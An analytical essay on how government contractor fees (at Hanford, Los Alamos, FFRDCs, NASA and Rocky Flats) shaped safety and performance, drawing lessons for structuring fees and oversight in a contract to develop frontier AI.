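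Hanford's releases and waste make the record much worse. Used reactor fuel contains iodine-131, which collects in the human thyroid. Half of it decays every eight days, so storing fuel for an extra 32 days before dissolving it would cut the iodine to a sixteenth. In 1945, when the Army wanted plutonium as soon as possible, the plant stored its fuel only briefly and released far more radioactive iodine than in any later year. Most people living downwind learned of the releases only after the government opened its records in 1986.

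DuPont earned nothing extra by processing the fuel sooner. The pressure to hurry came from the buyer, and the flat fee did not reduce it. The buyer went further four years later, in December 1949, when General Electric was running Hanford. General Electric deliberately processed fuel after only about 16 days of storage and released a large cloud of iodine, as a military experiment to improve methods of detecting Soviet plutonium plants.

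Hanford also put its liquid waste into underground tanks. *Federal Government Reviewing Hanford Contractor Payments* (Northwest News Network, 2012) described leaking tanks at what had become one of the most contaminated places on earth. Several contractors had run the site by then, so DuPont is not solely to blame. But the wartime plant delivered its plutonium within months, while some of the damage appeared decades later, long after the government could have withheld anyone's fee. Secrecy made this worse because outsiders could not object while the design could still be changed.

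### Who supervised the contractors?

If money does not make a contractor careful, the agency has to supervise it more closely. The AEC's field offices observed the plants, reviewed management decisions and dealt with the contractors every day. Ramey put the agency's own staff at about 7,000, in a programme that employed some 135,000 people. He also claimed that rivalry could replace profit as a motive for efficiency. For example, once General Electric and DuPont both made plutonium, each had a competitor, and the AEC compared costs between plants. He reported that unit costs fell for all the agency's main products over ten years, though he credited much of this to better technology.

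The National Research Council's *Improving Project Management in the Department of Energy* (1999) concluded that the contracts for running nuclear sites had always had weak financial controls, because the government absorbed the costs. It said that secrecy and the priority of national defence had made this weakness less obvious during the Cold War.

Supervision of the plants also deteriorated. Ramey had warned that a contractor rewarded for low costs might skimp on maintenance, and that the AEC would have to check carefully for this. DuPont had no such reward at Savannah River, but neglecting maintenance did not reduce its fee either. In 1987 the National Academy of Sciences called the plant "poorly maintained and modernized", and mainly blamed years of lax supervision by the Energy Department, which had inherited the AEC's weapons plants.

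The same government agency set the production targets, paid for repairs and judged whether the plant was safe. An AI project that adopted a nominal fee would do better to leave safety judgements to inspectors who do not answer to the people demanding results and who have the power to stop the work.

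## Do nonprofit laboratories with small fees behave differently?

Companies rarely work for a dollar, but the US government has a standing arrangement for buying research from organisations that mostly do not seek a profit. The government pays for a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), and a university, nonprofit or company runs it under a long-term contract. According to the Commission to Review the Effectiveness of the National Energy Laboratories (2015), 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories are FFRDCs, including Los Alamos in New Mexico, which designed the first atomic bombs.

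An FFRDC gets unusual access to government secrets and other companies' data, and gives up most outside business in return. *DoD Instruction 5000.77* (2018) bars the Department of Defense's centres from commercial work and from competing for most other contracts. Their operators must be nonprofits or universities, and staff who could influence a finding generally have to declare any stake above $15,000 in a single company. An AI lab on these terms would have no products to rush to market and no shareholders who would lose money if it paused work.

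### Why a nonprofit receives a fee

A nonprofit has some expenses that a cost-reimbursement contract does not cover. It has to pay salaries before the government reimburses it, and US rules generally do not let it bill the government for interest on money it borrows to pay them. It may also need to buy equipment years before it recovers the cost. An ordinary company could cover these expenses with profits from other work, but an FFRDC has agreed to forgo most of that work.

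The Defense Department therefore sets the fee according to need. DFARS's *Fee requirements for FFRDCs*, part of the defence purchasing rules in force in 2026, requires officials to consider first whether a nonprofit operator should get any fee. They look at its retained earnings, its plans for buildings and equipment, its cash needs and its unreimbursed costs. They may not use the department's standard method for setting profit, which gives contractors more for taking more risk. The operator has to justify each element of the fee, and officials check every year whether the justification has held up.

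Suppose a nonprofit lab took on the example contract, which costs $50 million a month for 20 months, and the buyer always reimbursed it two months late. The lab would have to borrow about $100 million, which at 6 per cent interest would cost $10 million over the contract. A fee based on need might therefore be $10 million plus a few smaller items, compared with the $80 million fixed fee. A two-month pause would add about $1 million in interest if the lab kept all its staff and chips, and the buyer could cover this at the next annual review, so the lab would neither gain nor lose by pausing.

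For decades, fees also paid for research that the operators chose themselves. *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (1995), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes how the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that gives the US Air Force technical support on military satellites, spent $11.5 million of its $15.5 million fee this way in 1993. Aerospace credited the research with a 50 per cent increase in the life expectancy of sensors on military weather satellites. It did not want the Air Force to reimburse the research as an ordinary cost, partly because programme managers with more immediate goals might refuse to fund it. Managers of an AI project might likewise refuse to fund safety research that would help only with later models, which is a reason to give the lab a research budget they cannot redirect. That budget does not have to come out of the fee, and current defence rules exclude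 from the fee any cost that the contract could reimburse.

Nonprofit status does not guarantee a small fee:

| Operator | Yearly fee | Share of costs or budget |
|---|---|---|
| Aerospace, 1993 | $15.5 million | 3.9% |
| University of California, Los Alamos, 2005 | Up to $8.7 million | 0.4% |
| Lockheed Martin, Sandia, since 1993 | About $25 million | 0.9% |
| Consortium with for-profit firms, Los Alamos, after 2006 | About $60 million | 2.7% |

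The shares for Los Alamos and Sandia are approximate because they are all based on the laboratories' 2014 budgets. Aerospace's fee was the largest relative to its costs, but without the research it would have been about 1 per cent of costs.

### Audits of nonprofit fees

Auditors have often objected to how nonprofits spent their fees. GAO's *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (1996) reports that the Defense Department's inspector general concluded that the department's FFRDCs had spent $43 million of their $46.9 million in fees for 1992 on things that fees should not cover. Most of that money went to research that the centres should have charged to overheads, so the problem was less serious than the total suggests. The findings at MITRE, another nonprofit that advises the department, were more embarrassing. Auditors judged that only 11 per cent of the fee spending they reviewed for 1993 was ordinary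 and necessary, and they objected to lavish entertainment and officers' personal expenses. GAO reported that MITRE planned to continue some of the spending the auditors had questioned.

The sums at Aerospace were small. In 1993 it spent $1.9 million of its fee and other corporate funds on unreimbursed expenses, including $58,700 for personal use of company cars and $25,000 for airline upgrades. The Defense Department replied that none of this was improper or illegal. According to GAO, the department later issued tighter guidance, which requires operators to itemise the costs a fee will cover and forbids using the fee for costs the purchasing rules expressly disallow.

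The complaint about company cars makes sense only because the nonprofits had justified their fees by need. A profit-making contractor could have spent its fee the same way without anyone objecting. A buyer that pays fees based on need has to keep checking what the operator needs. Such fees can also encourage waste, because an operator that saves money one year may get less the next.

A nonprofit may also want to protect its staff and budget. As defence spending fell in the early 1990s, Aerospace lost 27 per cent of its workforce and raised its spending on finding new business from about $55,000 in 1990 to $1.4 million in 1994. A nonprofit AI lab might resist a pause in training for similar reasons if it expected the project to cut its funding during the pause.

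### Los Alamos before and after 2006

The University of California ran Los Alamos alone from 1943 to 2006. The American Physical Society (2006) reported that the Energy Department put the contract out to competitive bidding after a series of safety, security and financial problems, though some at the laboratory thought critics had exaggerated them. The department offered the next operator up to $79 million a year, about nine times the university's maximum, hoping to attract stronger leadership, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Next Los Alamos Lab Manager to Get Hefty Pay Hike* (2005).

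UC Davis' *UC retains Los Alamos reins* reports that the winner was a consortium of the university and three companies, Bechtel, BWX Technologies and Washington Group International. The consortium took over in June 2006. This change of contractor is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on fees, because the laboratory kept its mission and most of its staff while the fee rose several-fold. In its first full year the consortium earned $58 million, according to a news story reposted on the blog LANL: The Rest of the Story. That was made up of a $22 million fixed fee and $36 million of a possible $51 million for performance.

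The change brought other costs. The consortium had to pay a state tax that the university was exempt from, and the government had to contribute $30 million to the employee pension fund. The National Research Council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013) put the total added cost on the order of $100 million a year, both at Los Alamos and at the Livermore laboratory in California, where the operator changed in a similar way. The laboratories had to absorb most of this within their budgets, which left less for research.

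The University of California had excelled at research at Los Alamos but had run the site badly. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, rated its operations "unsatisfactory" for 2004. It withheld more than $5 million, citing sloppy handling of sensitive material, security concerns and accounting lapses, according to Government Executive's *Nuclear agency withholds more than $5 million from Los Alamos operator* (2005). Yet NNSA rated the university's mission work "Outstanding" for its last eight months in charge, in the *FY2006 Appraisal of The University of California and Los Alamos National Laboratory*. After the handover, the Department of Energy (2007) cited the university for further operational failings, but a statute waived the $1.1 million penalty.

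This pattern fits the multitask model. A contractor with little money at stake puts its effort into what it already values, and a university values science more than document control. A frontier lab paid a small fee might likewise do excellent research on how models behave while neglecting the security of its own computers.

The record after 2006 was not clearly better. In October 2006, police found more than 1,000 pages of classified documents that had left the laboratory. The NNSA held the university responsible as the former sole manager, and the university paid $2.8 million to settle, according to Fox News. In its evaluation for 2007, the NNSA credited the consortium with only "some inroads" in improving operations. It cut the consortium's fee for 2014 heavily after a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground repository. The consortium also lost contract years it could have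 earned.

These incidents are too few to show whether the laboratory became safer. Much else changed in 2006, including the director, the senior managers and the employees' benefits. The department also raised the fee when the laboratory's reputation was at a low point, so some improvement was likely under any operator.

Sandia, a third weapons laboratory, is a rough comparison, because Lockheed Martin had run it for about the same fee since 1993. The National Research Council's committee found many of the same management problems there and concluded that the new contracts had not caused them. It also asked dozens of scientists and engineers at the three laboratories for examples of fees distorting the management of research, and got none. So the larger fee doesn't seem to have harmed the science or made operations obviously safer.

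Since November 2018 the operator of Los Alamos has been Triad National Security, a partnership of the University of California, the Texas A&M University System and the nonprofit research organisation Battelle. The laboratory is therefore run by nonprofits again, but the fee is still large. Exchange Monitor reported that the University of California expected about $22.5 million in fees for 2019 from Los Alamos and Livermore, roughly a quarter of what the two operators could earn. That implies a total of about $90 million, whereas the university once ran both laboratories for less than $20 million a year in fees.

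### Do large fees damage trust?

Two official reviews advised the government to stop using award fees at these laboratories. Congress set up the first, the Augustine–Mies panel, which reported in 2014. Mies (2016), in *Prepared Statement by Co-Chairman, Admiral Richard Mies*, told Congress that award fees had "diverted substantial energy and resources from mission execution". He said a relationship once based on open communication and mutual trust had become distant and occasionally adversarial. The panel wanted fixed fees that fairly paid operators for their investment and risk, with contract extensions as the main reward for good work. In 2015 the Commission to Review the Effectiveness of the National Energy Laboratories also recommended a fixed fee, set at competitive rates. Neither review proposed returning to a token fee.

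Trust matters for safety because officials often learn about a problem only if the contractor tells them. If a lab's managers expect to lose part of the fee each time they report a problem, they may wait until they are sure it is real, which could be too late with a dangerous model.

The opposing view is that a fee gives the government leverage, since it can withhold money from a contractor that it cannot easily replace. Industry executives also warned that the Energy Department could lose bidders without performance and award fees (Nartker and Fletcher, 2015, *Without Fee Incentives, DOE Risks Losing Competition, Industry Execs Say*). They had an obvious interest in saying so, but *Evolving the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (Barela, Ho and colleagues, 2022), an internal NNSA review, confirmed part of their claim, finding that award fees had dramatically increased the number of companies bidding.

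Barela and colleagues nonetheless recommended returning to fixed fees, after more than 250 interviews with government and contractor staff. Interviewees repeatedly told them that award fees did not motivate most of the workforce or the laboratories' top leaders. The fees did matter to the parent companies' boards, who wanted good scores even when this could conflict with the laboratory's priorities. That may explain how a fee could take up managers' time without improving their work. Many federal officials shared these complaints, so they did not come only from contractors' managers, who would naturally prefer a fee that nobody can cut. The review recommended keeping award fees for complex construction projects, where cost and progress are easier to measure.

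Award fees are probably not the main cause of the distrust. A later National Academies review found that relations had improved and were no longer "dysfunctional", even though the NNSA still used award fees. The National Research Council's committee had blamed the earlier distrust partly on officials' growing control over details, such as requiring approval to buy office supplies.

In October 2022 the NNSA's head, Jill Hruby, had not decided whether to adopt the review's recommendations, according to Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor (2022). As of late 2024, the Energy Department's rule on laboratory fees, *Special considerations*, allowed officials to pay either a fixed fee no larger than the contractor's financial risk or a base fee plus a performance fee that they could reduce for poor work. The rule also allowed them to consider whether a fee would attract good contractors or improve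 performance, reasons that do not appear in the Defense Department's need-based rules.

### AI labs with a public mission

Some AI labs have adopted part of the nonprofit model. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. OpenAI's main business has the same legal form, and a nonprofit foundation controls it. But both companies have raised billions of dollars from investors and given shares to their staff, and they earn their money by selling AI models.

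The governance of these frontier labs may allow directors to choose caution over profit, but the labs would still give up sales and research. FFRDC operators largely avoid that loss because the rules keep them out of commercial work. A fee based on need would suit the frontier labs badly, because it covers items such as interest and equipment but not the sales and research they would lose.

The general federal rules still allow an industrial firm to run an FFRDC through a separate operating unit. An AI company could create such a unit for the project, with its own managers and computers and no commercial products. The unit's staff would also have to give up their shares in the parent company, or they would still gain whenever its value rose. Even then, the parent's board might press the unit to favour its interests, as Barela and colleagues found at the weapons laboratories.

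The nonprofit approach may be easier to apply to testing than to training. Some defence FFRDCs, including Aerospace, evaluate systems that for-profit companies build. If an AI project gave training and testing to separate contractors, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests, the tester could be a nonprofit centre that earns a small fee and has no stake in the AI system's release. The project would have to guarantee the centre's funding during a pause, so that its staff could recommend one without risking their jobs.

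## Do fees awarded by the government's judgment track performance?

The main objection in the reviews of the weapons laboratories was that award fees damaged trust and took up managers' time. Auditors make the more basic complaint that contractors usually receive most of the award fee even when the work goes badly. If that is right, an AI lab could neglect safety under this type of contract and lose very little.

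### One award-fee period

NASA hired Boeing to build the core stages of the Space Launch System, the rocket for its Moon missions. *NASA's Management of the Space Launch System Stages Contract* (2018), an audit by NASA's inspector general, describes how the agency sets Boeing's award fees. The last period in the audit ran from October 2016 to September 2017.

NASA first writes a plan that gives each criterion a weight. For Boeing, technical performance counted for 35 per cent of the score, management for 30, cost control for 25 and subcontracting to small businesses for 10. During the evaluation period, NASA staff called technical monitors noted the contractor's strengths and weaknesses. Another official compiled their reports for an evaluation board, chaired by the rocket programme's own manager. The board recommended a score to a fee-determining official, who decided.

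NASA pays Boeing 80 per cent of the available fee in monthly instalments and settles the balance after it decides the award. In this period Boeing scored 86 out of 100, or "very good", so it earned $24.4 million, 86 per cent of the $28.4 million available. The inspector general applied the same criteria and would have paid nothing. Costs were more than 10 per cent over the year's plan, and manufacturing problems had helped to delay delivery of the first core stage for testing by 14 months.

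Some contracts also guarantee a base fee. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) put the limit for defence contracts at 3 per cent of the contract's value, and estimated that about 60 per cent of the department's cost-plus-award-fee contracts had no base fee. Rollover was also common. It moves unearned fee into a later period and gives the contractor a second chance to earn it.

Rollover can almost remove the penalty for a bad score. Suppose the buyer in the example contract divides its $100 million pool into four periods of $25 million, and the lab normally scores 90. If the lab cuts corners in the first period and scores 60, it earns $15 million instead of $22.5 million. With full rollover, the buyer adds the unearned $10 million to the second period's pool, and a score of 90 then earns the lab $31.5 million, for a total of $46.5 million. A lab that scored 90 in both periods would earn $47.25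 million. After two periods, rollover has therefore reduced the penalty from $7.5 million to $0.75 million.

### What the auditors found

A 2005 GAO study examined a random sample of 93 from 597 large defence contracts with award or incentive fees. It estimated that the median award-fee contract paid 90 per cent of the available fee, and that the Department of Defense had paid about $8 billion in award fees regardless of how the programmes turned out. Contractors received 70 per cent or less of the available fee in only 9 per cent of evaluation periods, and nothing in 1 per cent.

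In *NASA Procurement* (2007), GAO then examined NASA's ten largest award-fee contracts. NASA had paid 80 to 99 per cent of the available fee on each, almost $1 billion in total. The table lists some of the worst mismatches between fees and performance from the two studies.

| Programme | Cost growth | Delay | Share of award fee paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 41% | 33 months | 85% |
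| Infrared satellites | 99.5% | Over 12 months | 74% |
| F/A-22 fighter | 47% | 27 months | 91% |
| Joint Strike Fighter | 30% | 11 months | 100% |
| NASA's Earth-observation data system | Over 50% | Over 2 years | 97% |

The Defense Department cancelled the Comanche helicopter in 2004, after paying its main contractor $202.5 million in award fees. The development cost of the infrared satellites nearly doubled, rising by $3.7 billion, while their contractor earned $160.4 million in award fees. By GAO's calculation, the Joint Strike Fighter's main contractor earned 100 per cent of its award fees, because the programme let the contractor try again later for every dollar it failed to earn, and GAO left out any fee that a contractor could still win.

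GAO blamed the criteria for much of this. On one Navy shipbuilding contract, half the award fee, or $28 million, depended on management matters such as responding to officials and submitting paperwork on time. Most contracts also paid a significant part of the fee for merely satisfactory work, and about half used rollover, which gave contractors another chance to earn an estimated $669 million. Board members had received training on an estimated 88 per cent of contracts, so poor training does not seem to have been the cause. NASA sometimes used too many criteria for any one of them to matter. Its contract for running the Jet Propulsion Laboratory had 108 in 2005, under three main headings.

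These findings do not prove that officials misjudged the contractors. GAO acknowledged that weapons programmes often begin with unrealistic budgets and immature technology, which are partly the government's fault. It also drew no conclusion about whether any particular NASA fee was justified.

The Joint Strike Fighter later provided a better test. GAO's *Federal Contracting* (2009) reports that the programme introduced formulas for software performance, military capability and cost control, which determined about 30 per cent of the award fee. The contractor then consistently scored lower in those areas than it had under vaguer criteria, and the programme saved almost $29 million in less than two years. The earlier scores were probably too generous, but these results do not show that the aircraft improved.

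### What the reforms changed

The Defense Department told its officials in 2006 to make rollover the exception. In 2007 it barred award fees for unsatisfactory work and capped them at half the pool for satisfactory work. GAO had recommended no award fee for satisfactory work, but the department did not adopt this, according to GAO's record of the recommendations. Under its *Award Fee Administrative Changes* (2007), NASA began requiring officials to compare costs and benefits in writing before choosing an award-fee contract. The White House budget office sent similar guidance to all agencies in December 2007, and in 2008 Congress ordered changes to the general purchasing rules.

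The limits on rollover reduced its use. GAO had estimated in 2005 that 52 per cent of defence award-fee contracts used rollover, but found it in only 4 per cent of the programmes it sampled for the 2009 report. GAO expected the change to save more than $450 million on eight programmes by late 2010.

Scores stayed high, with the median payment between 2005 and 2008 at 91 per cent of the available fee at the Energy Department and 95 per cent at the health department, though only 83 per cent at Homeland Security. Many of these periods came before the new guidance, so they are a weak test of it. But GAO also found that none of the five agencies had a way to tell whether award fees improved performance. When NASA OIG audited NASA's award-fee contracts some years later, the agency still wasn't collecting the data it needed to do this. The audit also identified $69.7 million in incorrect payments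 and questioned costs.

The Space Launch System suggests the old problem persisted. By September 2017 NASA had paid Boeing $323 million, or 90 per cent of the award and incentive fees available, and the inspector general questioned nearly $64 million of that amount. NASA could not recover the money because it had classified the contract as a service contract, which made each period's fee final. When NASA buys a finished product, it can treat earlier fees as provisional and reclaim some of them after delivery. Provisional fees would suit an AI project better, because a model's dangers may become apparent only near the end.

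Between September 2021 and September 2023, defence inspectors sent Boeing 71 requests to correct quality problems at the rocket's factory. NASA OIG's *NASA's Management of Space Launch System Block 1B Development* (2024) recommended financial penalties, but NASA refused. It preferred to rely on the contract's existing award-fee provisions, according to Flying's *NASA Investigation Finds Boeing Hindering Americans' Return to Moon*. Those provisions had done little to deter overspending. NASA OIG noted in another audit that cost control typically made up only 25 per cent of the award-fee score, so even large overruns had little effect on the fee.

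In March 2026 NASA ordered Boeing to stop work on the rocket's new upper stage. By then that part of the contract had more than doubled in value to almost $2 billion, and the stage had no delivery date, according to NASA OIG's *NASA's Management of Programs and Projects After Mission Termination* (2026).

### Safety scores at Rocky Flats

These audits mostly compare fees with cost, schedule and capability. The best evidence on safety comes from Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for nuclear weapons. Another contractor later cleaned up the site under an incentive fee.

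Rockwell International ran the Rocky Flats plant for the Energy Department until the end of 1989. The company scored well in its half-yearly evaluations, which nobody at headquarters reviewed, and received $26.8 million in award fees for fiscal years 1986 to 1988 despite significant environmental, safety and health problems. GAO's *DOE's Award Fees at Rocky Flats Do Not Adequately Reflect Environmental, Safety* (1989) found that the department had played down these problems and put more emphasis on production.

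The department accepted much of the criticism. It required environment, safety and health to make up at least 51 per cent of the evaluation, and made local officials get headquarters' agreement to each award. It also let them withhold the fee for unsatisfactory safety work, according to GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1989). As written, these rules gave contractors a fairly strong incentive to work safely.

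Its first trial at Rocky Flats covered April to June 1991, when a new contractor, EG&G, was running the plant. The evaluation board scored EG&G in ten areas, five of them covering environment, safety and health, and gave it 76 overall. That score was "satisfactory", which earned no award fee under this contract. The fee-determining official, who managed the department's Rocky Flats office, raised the score to 86, or "good", which earned EG&G $1,733,300.

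The board had listed 29 significant deficiencies, while the plan defined "good" as having none. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1992) reports that the official did not dispute the board's findings, but did not address the deficiencies in his written justification. He praised EG&G's efforts to create a safety culture, which the board had found insufficiently effective, and mentioned punctual deliveries of non-nuclear products and better press coverage.

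The official argued that the board had held EG&G to absolute standards and given it too little credit for progress. EG&G had taken over a plant in terrible condition, and he did not expect any contractor to meet the new standards so soon. His argument is reasonable, because a company has little reason to take on a dangerous site if it will be penalized for its predecessor's failures. But the plan could have set targets for progress in advance. By changing the standard afterwards, the official made it hard for EG&G to believe that a serious deficiency would ever cost it money.

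He also raised the overall score without changing the scores for the ten areas, so nobody could tell how much safety had counted. When GAO asked about this, he replied that everything EG&G did at the plant related directly or indirectly to environment, safety and health. By that reasoning, any work the contractor did would satisfy the 51 per cent rule.

The department's safety office objected that the justification did not support the higher fee, but its role was only advisory. He needed the agreement of Defense Programs, the office responsible for weapons work, which fully supported him. GAO examined only one three-month period, so it's unclear how often this happened. But the case shows that giving safety most of the weight in the score has little effect if the people responsible for production can overrule the score.

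### Why scores drift upward

Part of the explanation is that many evaluators start from full marks. Research that GAO reviewed in 2005 found that many board members and fee-determining officials deducted points for specific failures, when they were supposed to start from zero and add points for what the contractor had earned. When evaluators deduct from full marks, a contractor loses no points for problems that the monitors miss. This is especially worrying for safety, since the worst weaknesses are often the ones nobody has noticed.

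Rating labels also stop reflecting actual performance. An Air Force contracting official told GAO that a contractor "has to do a pretty bad job" to be rated "good", a rating that paid more than 85 per cent of the fee. On the Space Launch System, the technical monitors listed strengths and weaknesses without rating them, which made it easier for more senior officials to choose a generous score.

The evaluators also have personal reasons to avoid giving low scores. A generous score costs them nothing, because the fee comes from public money. On major weapons programmes, most board members come from the office that runs the programme, so a low score for the contractor may reflect badly on them. They also have to keep working with the company, which may contest the score. NASA paid Northrop Grumman to resolve a dispute over award fees on the same rocket, and NASA OIG's *NASA's Management of the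 Space Launch System Booster and Engine Contracts* (2024) questioned $24.5 million of those payments.

### The case for judgment

High payments could also mean that the incentive works. A contractor's incentive depends on how much its fee would fall if it behaved worse, which an average does not show. A lab that earned 90 per cent of the available fee every time because it knew that carelessness would reduce this to 40 per cent would have a strong incentive, even though its fee never varied.

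Some evidence suggests that officials do withhold fees. In one Homeland Security contract for aircraft maintenance, the contractor received the minimum passing score after it switched to a more expensive way of disposing of hazardous waste without telling the government. When it then failed to respond to criticism, it received no award fee for two periods. In Defense Department data for 2007, lower fees were also associated with poor cost or schedule efficiency. Officials believed that incentives had improved performance on an estimated 77 per cent of the contracts in GAO's 2005 study, often because the contractor's managers paid more attention. These officials were assessing their own contracts, but attention from senior managers is useful to a buyer who wants them to deal with a safety problem.

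Judgment can also reward conduct that no formula anticipates. NASA defended Boeing's scores partly by citing improvements to the rocket's requirements, made during the work with a focus on long-term safety and efficiency. The inspector general was not persuaded, and Boeing's poor management explains most of the delays. Still, an auditor who checks only cost and schedule would overlook any real gain in safety. Some of the remedies that auditors favour would make this problem worse in AI development. GAO praised the Airborne Laser programme for tying its award fee to a successful demonstration by December 2004. The contractor missed the date and lost all $73.6 million. An AI lab on the same terms would have a strong incentive to ignore a warning sign shortly before the deadline.

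### How would several governments score an AI lab?

None of these audits covers a board that represents several governments, so we can only infer how one would behave. The members would probably disagree about how much delay safety is worth, and averaging their scores could hide a serious warning. Suppose five members score a lab's safety effort at 90, 90, 85, 80 and 50, and the last score is low because that government's experts found that the lab could not shut down a training run quickly. The average is 79, which would count as "excellent" on the Defense Department's scale. It would be safer to let any member that documents a serious deficiency cap the safety score until the lab fixes the problem. But a government might abuse this power to favour its own companies, so independent experts should have to confirm the deficiency.

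The board would also need people who can judge a lab's internal safeguards, and this is difficult even in older industries. The Energy Department has supervised nuclear contractors for decades, yet Camden (2026) reported in *GAO Urges DOE to Set Clearer Standards for Cleanup Oversight* that GAO found the department still lacks clear criteria for evaluating contractors' oversight at three cleanup sites. An AI board could start with conduct it can check, such as how soon the lab reported warning signs and whether it passed an unannounced shutdown drill. It should ask the monitors to rate each item in writing before the board meets, so anyone can later see where a score changed.

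The plan would have to explicitly adjust its cost and schedule targets for any justified pause. Otherwise, a board applying ordinary cost and schedule criteria could punish a lab for stopping at the right time. In the example contract, a two-month pause would count as a 10 per cent overrun. Boeing's overrun in 2017 was about that size, and it was one reason the inspector general would have paid no fee.

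The most important choice may be who makes the final decision on the fee. At Rocky Flats, it was the official trying to get the plant running again. An AI project could put the safety fee in a separate pool, with no rollover of unearned fees to later periods, and let an independent inspector lower the board's safety score but not raise it.

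## Can a fee formula balance cost, schedule and technical performance?

By agreeing a fee formula before work starts, a buyer can stop officials from inflating scores. The contractor can then calculate what an extra month or test will cost it. But it can just as easily calculate what it would gain by leaving the test out, so a buyer that cares about safety should be wary.

### The cost formula

An incentive-fee contract usually starts from cost:

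fee = target fee + contractor's share × (target cost − actual cost)

The contract also sets a minimum and a maximum fee. Suppose the example contract, with its target cost of $1,000 million, target fee of $80 million and 80/20 share ratio, limits the fee to between $20 million and $140 million. The fee reaches its maximum at a cost of $700 million, where 80 + 0.20 × (1,000 − 700) = 140, and its minimum at a cost of $1,300 million. At costs outside that range, the fee stops changing, so the lab has the same incentives as under a fixed fee.

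Within the range, a pause that costs $50 million a month reduces the lab's fee by $10 million a month. If the work was otherwise on target, the lab would reach its minimum fee after six months and could then keep pausing without losing any more of its fee. A lab that had already overspent by $300 million through bad management could pause from the first day without losing any fee. The formula therefore discourages pauses most on a well-run project.

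A buyer can soften this with a neutral band around the target. GAO's *Defense Contracting* (2017), a review of 35 defence contracts and orders with incentive or award fees, includes two Navy ship-repair contracts with such a band. The contractor received its full fee if costs came out between 10 per cent below and 6 per cent above the target, and lost 50 cents for every dollar outside the band in either direction. On those terms, the lab in the example could pause for about five weeks and keep its $80 million. If it cut costs to $800 million, it would lose $50 million. Penalising underspending removes the reward for skipping tests on a large scale, but it also discourages any genuine saving of more than 10 per cent.

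### What changes under a ceiling price

A fixed-price incentive contract shares costs in the same way but limits the buyer's total payment. Suppose the ceiling is $1,250 million and the buyer's share is 80 per cent. Above a certain cost, called the point of total assumption, the buyer has reached its limit and the contractor bears every further dollar:

point of total assumption = target cost + (ceiling price − target price) / buyer's share

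The target price is the target cost plus the target profit, or $1,080 million. The point of total assumption is therefore 1,000 + (1,250 − 1,080) / 0.80 = $1,212.5 million, where the lab's profit has fallen to $37.5 million. Until costs reach that point, each month of pausing reduces the lab's profit by $10 million. A further month would reduce it by $50 million, leaving the lab with a loss of $12.5 million.

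This jump would probably come at the worst time, late in the project, when the model is at its most capable and testers are most likely to find a reason to stop. Overruns accumulate, so that is when a lab is most likely to be near the point of total assumption.

US defence officials start negotiations from harsher terms. DFARS *Subpart 216.4* suggests a ceiling of 120 per cent of target cost and a 50/50 share ratio. With the same target profit of $80 million, each month of pausing would cost the lab $25 million from the start, and the lab would make a loss if it paused for just over three months.

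### What is a month worth?

Buyers can add rewards for faster delivery and technical performance to the cost formula. The US Army did something similar in its 1908 contract with the Wright brothers, which set a price of $25,000 for an aircraft that could fly at 40 miles an hour, plus or minus $2,500 for each mile an hour above or below that. The aircraft reached 42, so the brothers received $30,000. Hildebrandt (2010) points out in *Performance, Award Fee and Cost Incentives during System Design and Development* that the Army had in effect told the brothers how much it was willing to spend on airspeed.

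The Wrights paid all their own costs. When the buyer shares the costs, a reward equal to the full value of an improvement would lead the contractor to overspend, because the contractor pays only part of the bill. Hildebrandt correctly says the extra fee should equal the contractor's share of costs multiplied by the improvement's value to the buyer. If the contractor's share is 20 per cent, an improvement worth $10 million should earn it an extra $2 million. The contractor will then make the improvement if it costs less than $10 million in total.

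The rule also works in reverse. If the example contract cuts the fee by $10 million for each month of delay, the buyer implicitly values a month at $50 million. Suppose a test campaign would take two months and add $100 million to the project's costs. The lab would lose $20 million for the delay and another $20 million through the share ratio, for a total of half its target fee. The buyer has therefore put a price on the campaign, perhaps without anyone noticing. A lab with no other reason to run the campaign would do so only if the contract paid at least $40 million for it, and the buyer should offer that much only if it values the campaign at $200 million or more.

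For a dangerous model, the campaign could easily be worth more. If it lowered the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one percentage point, it would be worth $1 billion, and the correct extra fee would be $200 million, which is more than the maximum fee in the example. The Logistics Management Institute's *An Examination of the Foundations of Incentive Contracting* (1968), a study for the Defense Department, found the same problem with very damaging delays, where a penalty that matched the full damage could be more than a contractor would accept. The study advised that the government should generally make punctual delivery a firm requirement if lateness would probably make a programme fail. An AI buyer could likewise make its most important safety work a firm requirement.

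### Balancing several incentives

American officials had high hopes for these formulas in the 1960s. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, argued that the government would save 10 cents for each dollar it moved from fixed-fee to fixed-price incentive contracts. According to Hildebrandt, cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts fell from 39 to 14 per cent of military procurement spending between 1960 and 1964. NASA went further on its Gemini spacecraft, using a formula in which the reward for performance also depended on cost and schedule. In a joint guide in 1969, NASA and the Defense Department said that performance incentives should communicate the government's objectives and tie profit to the value of the combined result.

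Officials found it hard to state those objectives accurately. The Logistics Management Institute and an Air Force team reviewed more than 20 existing contracts with officials who had helped write them. Together they drew curves joining outcomes that the government would value equally. One curve might join a cheap, modest product to an expensive, excellent one. In every case, the officials concluded that something in their contract misrepresented what the government wanted. The member governments of an AI project could try this before signing, by asking one another how long a delay they would accept for a particular test.

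The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Structuring multiple-incentive contracts*, in its March 2026 edition, says a good arrangement should "compel trade-off decisions among the incentive areas". The regulation also requires a cost incentive or constraint, so that a contractor earns nothing extra for performance that costs more than it is worth. These principles make sense for an aircraft's speed and range but suit catastrophic risk badly, because a buyer would not want a lab to trade away its ability to shut down a model for earlier delivery.

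The Logistics Management Institute doubted that performance incentives had much effect. It found that contractors commit to a technical approach early and can then change little except cost and timing, so it recommended dropping these incentives. The Defense Department replied that it planned no basic policy changes. A frontier lab can change more late in a project. It can add safeguards or stop a training run in the last weeks, as OpenAI's pauses in 2026 suggest, so a fee formula could affect its decisions for longer.

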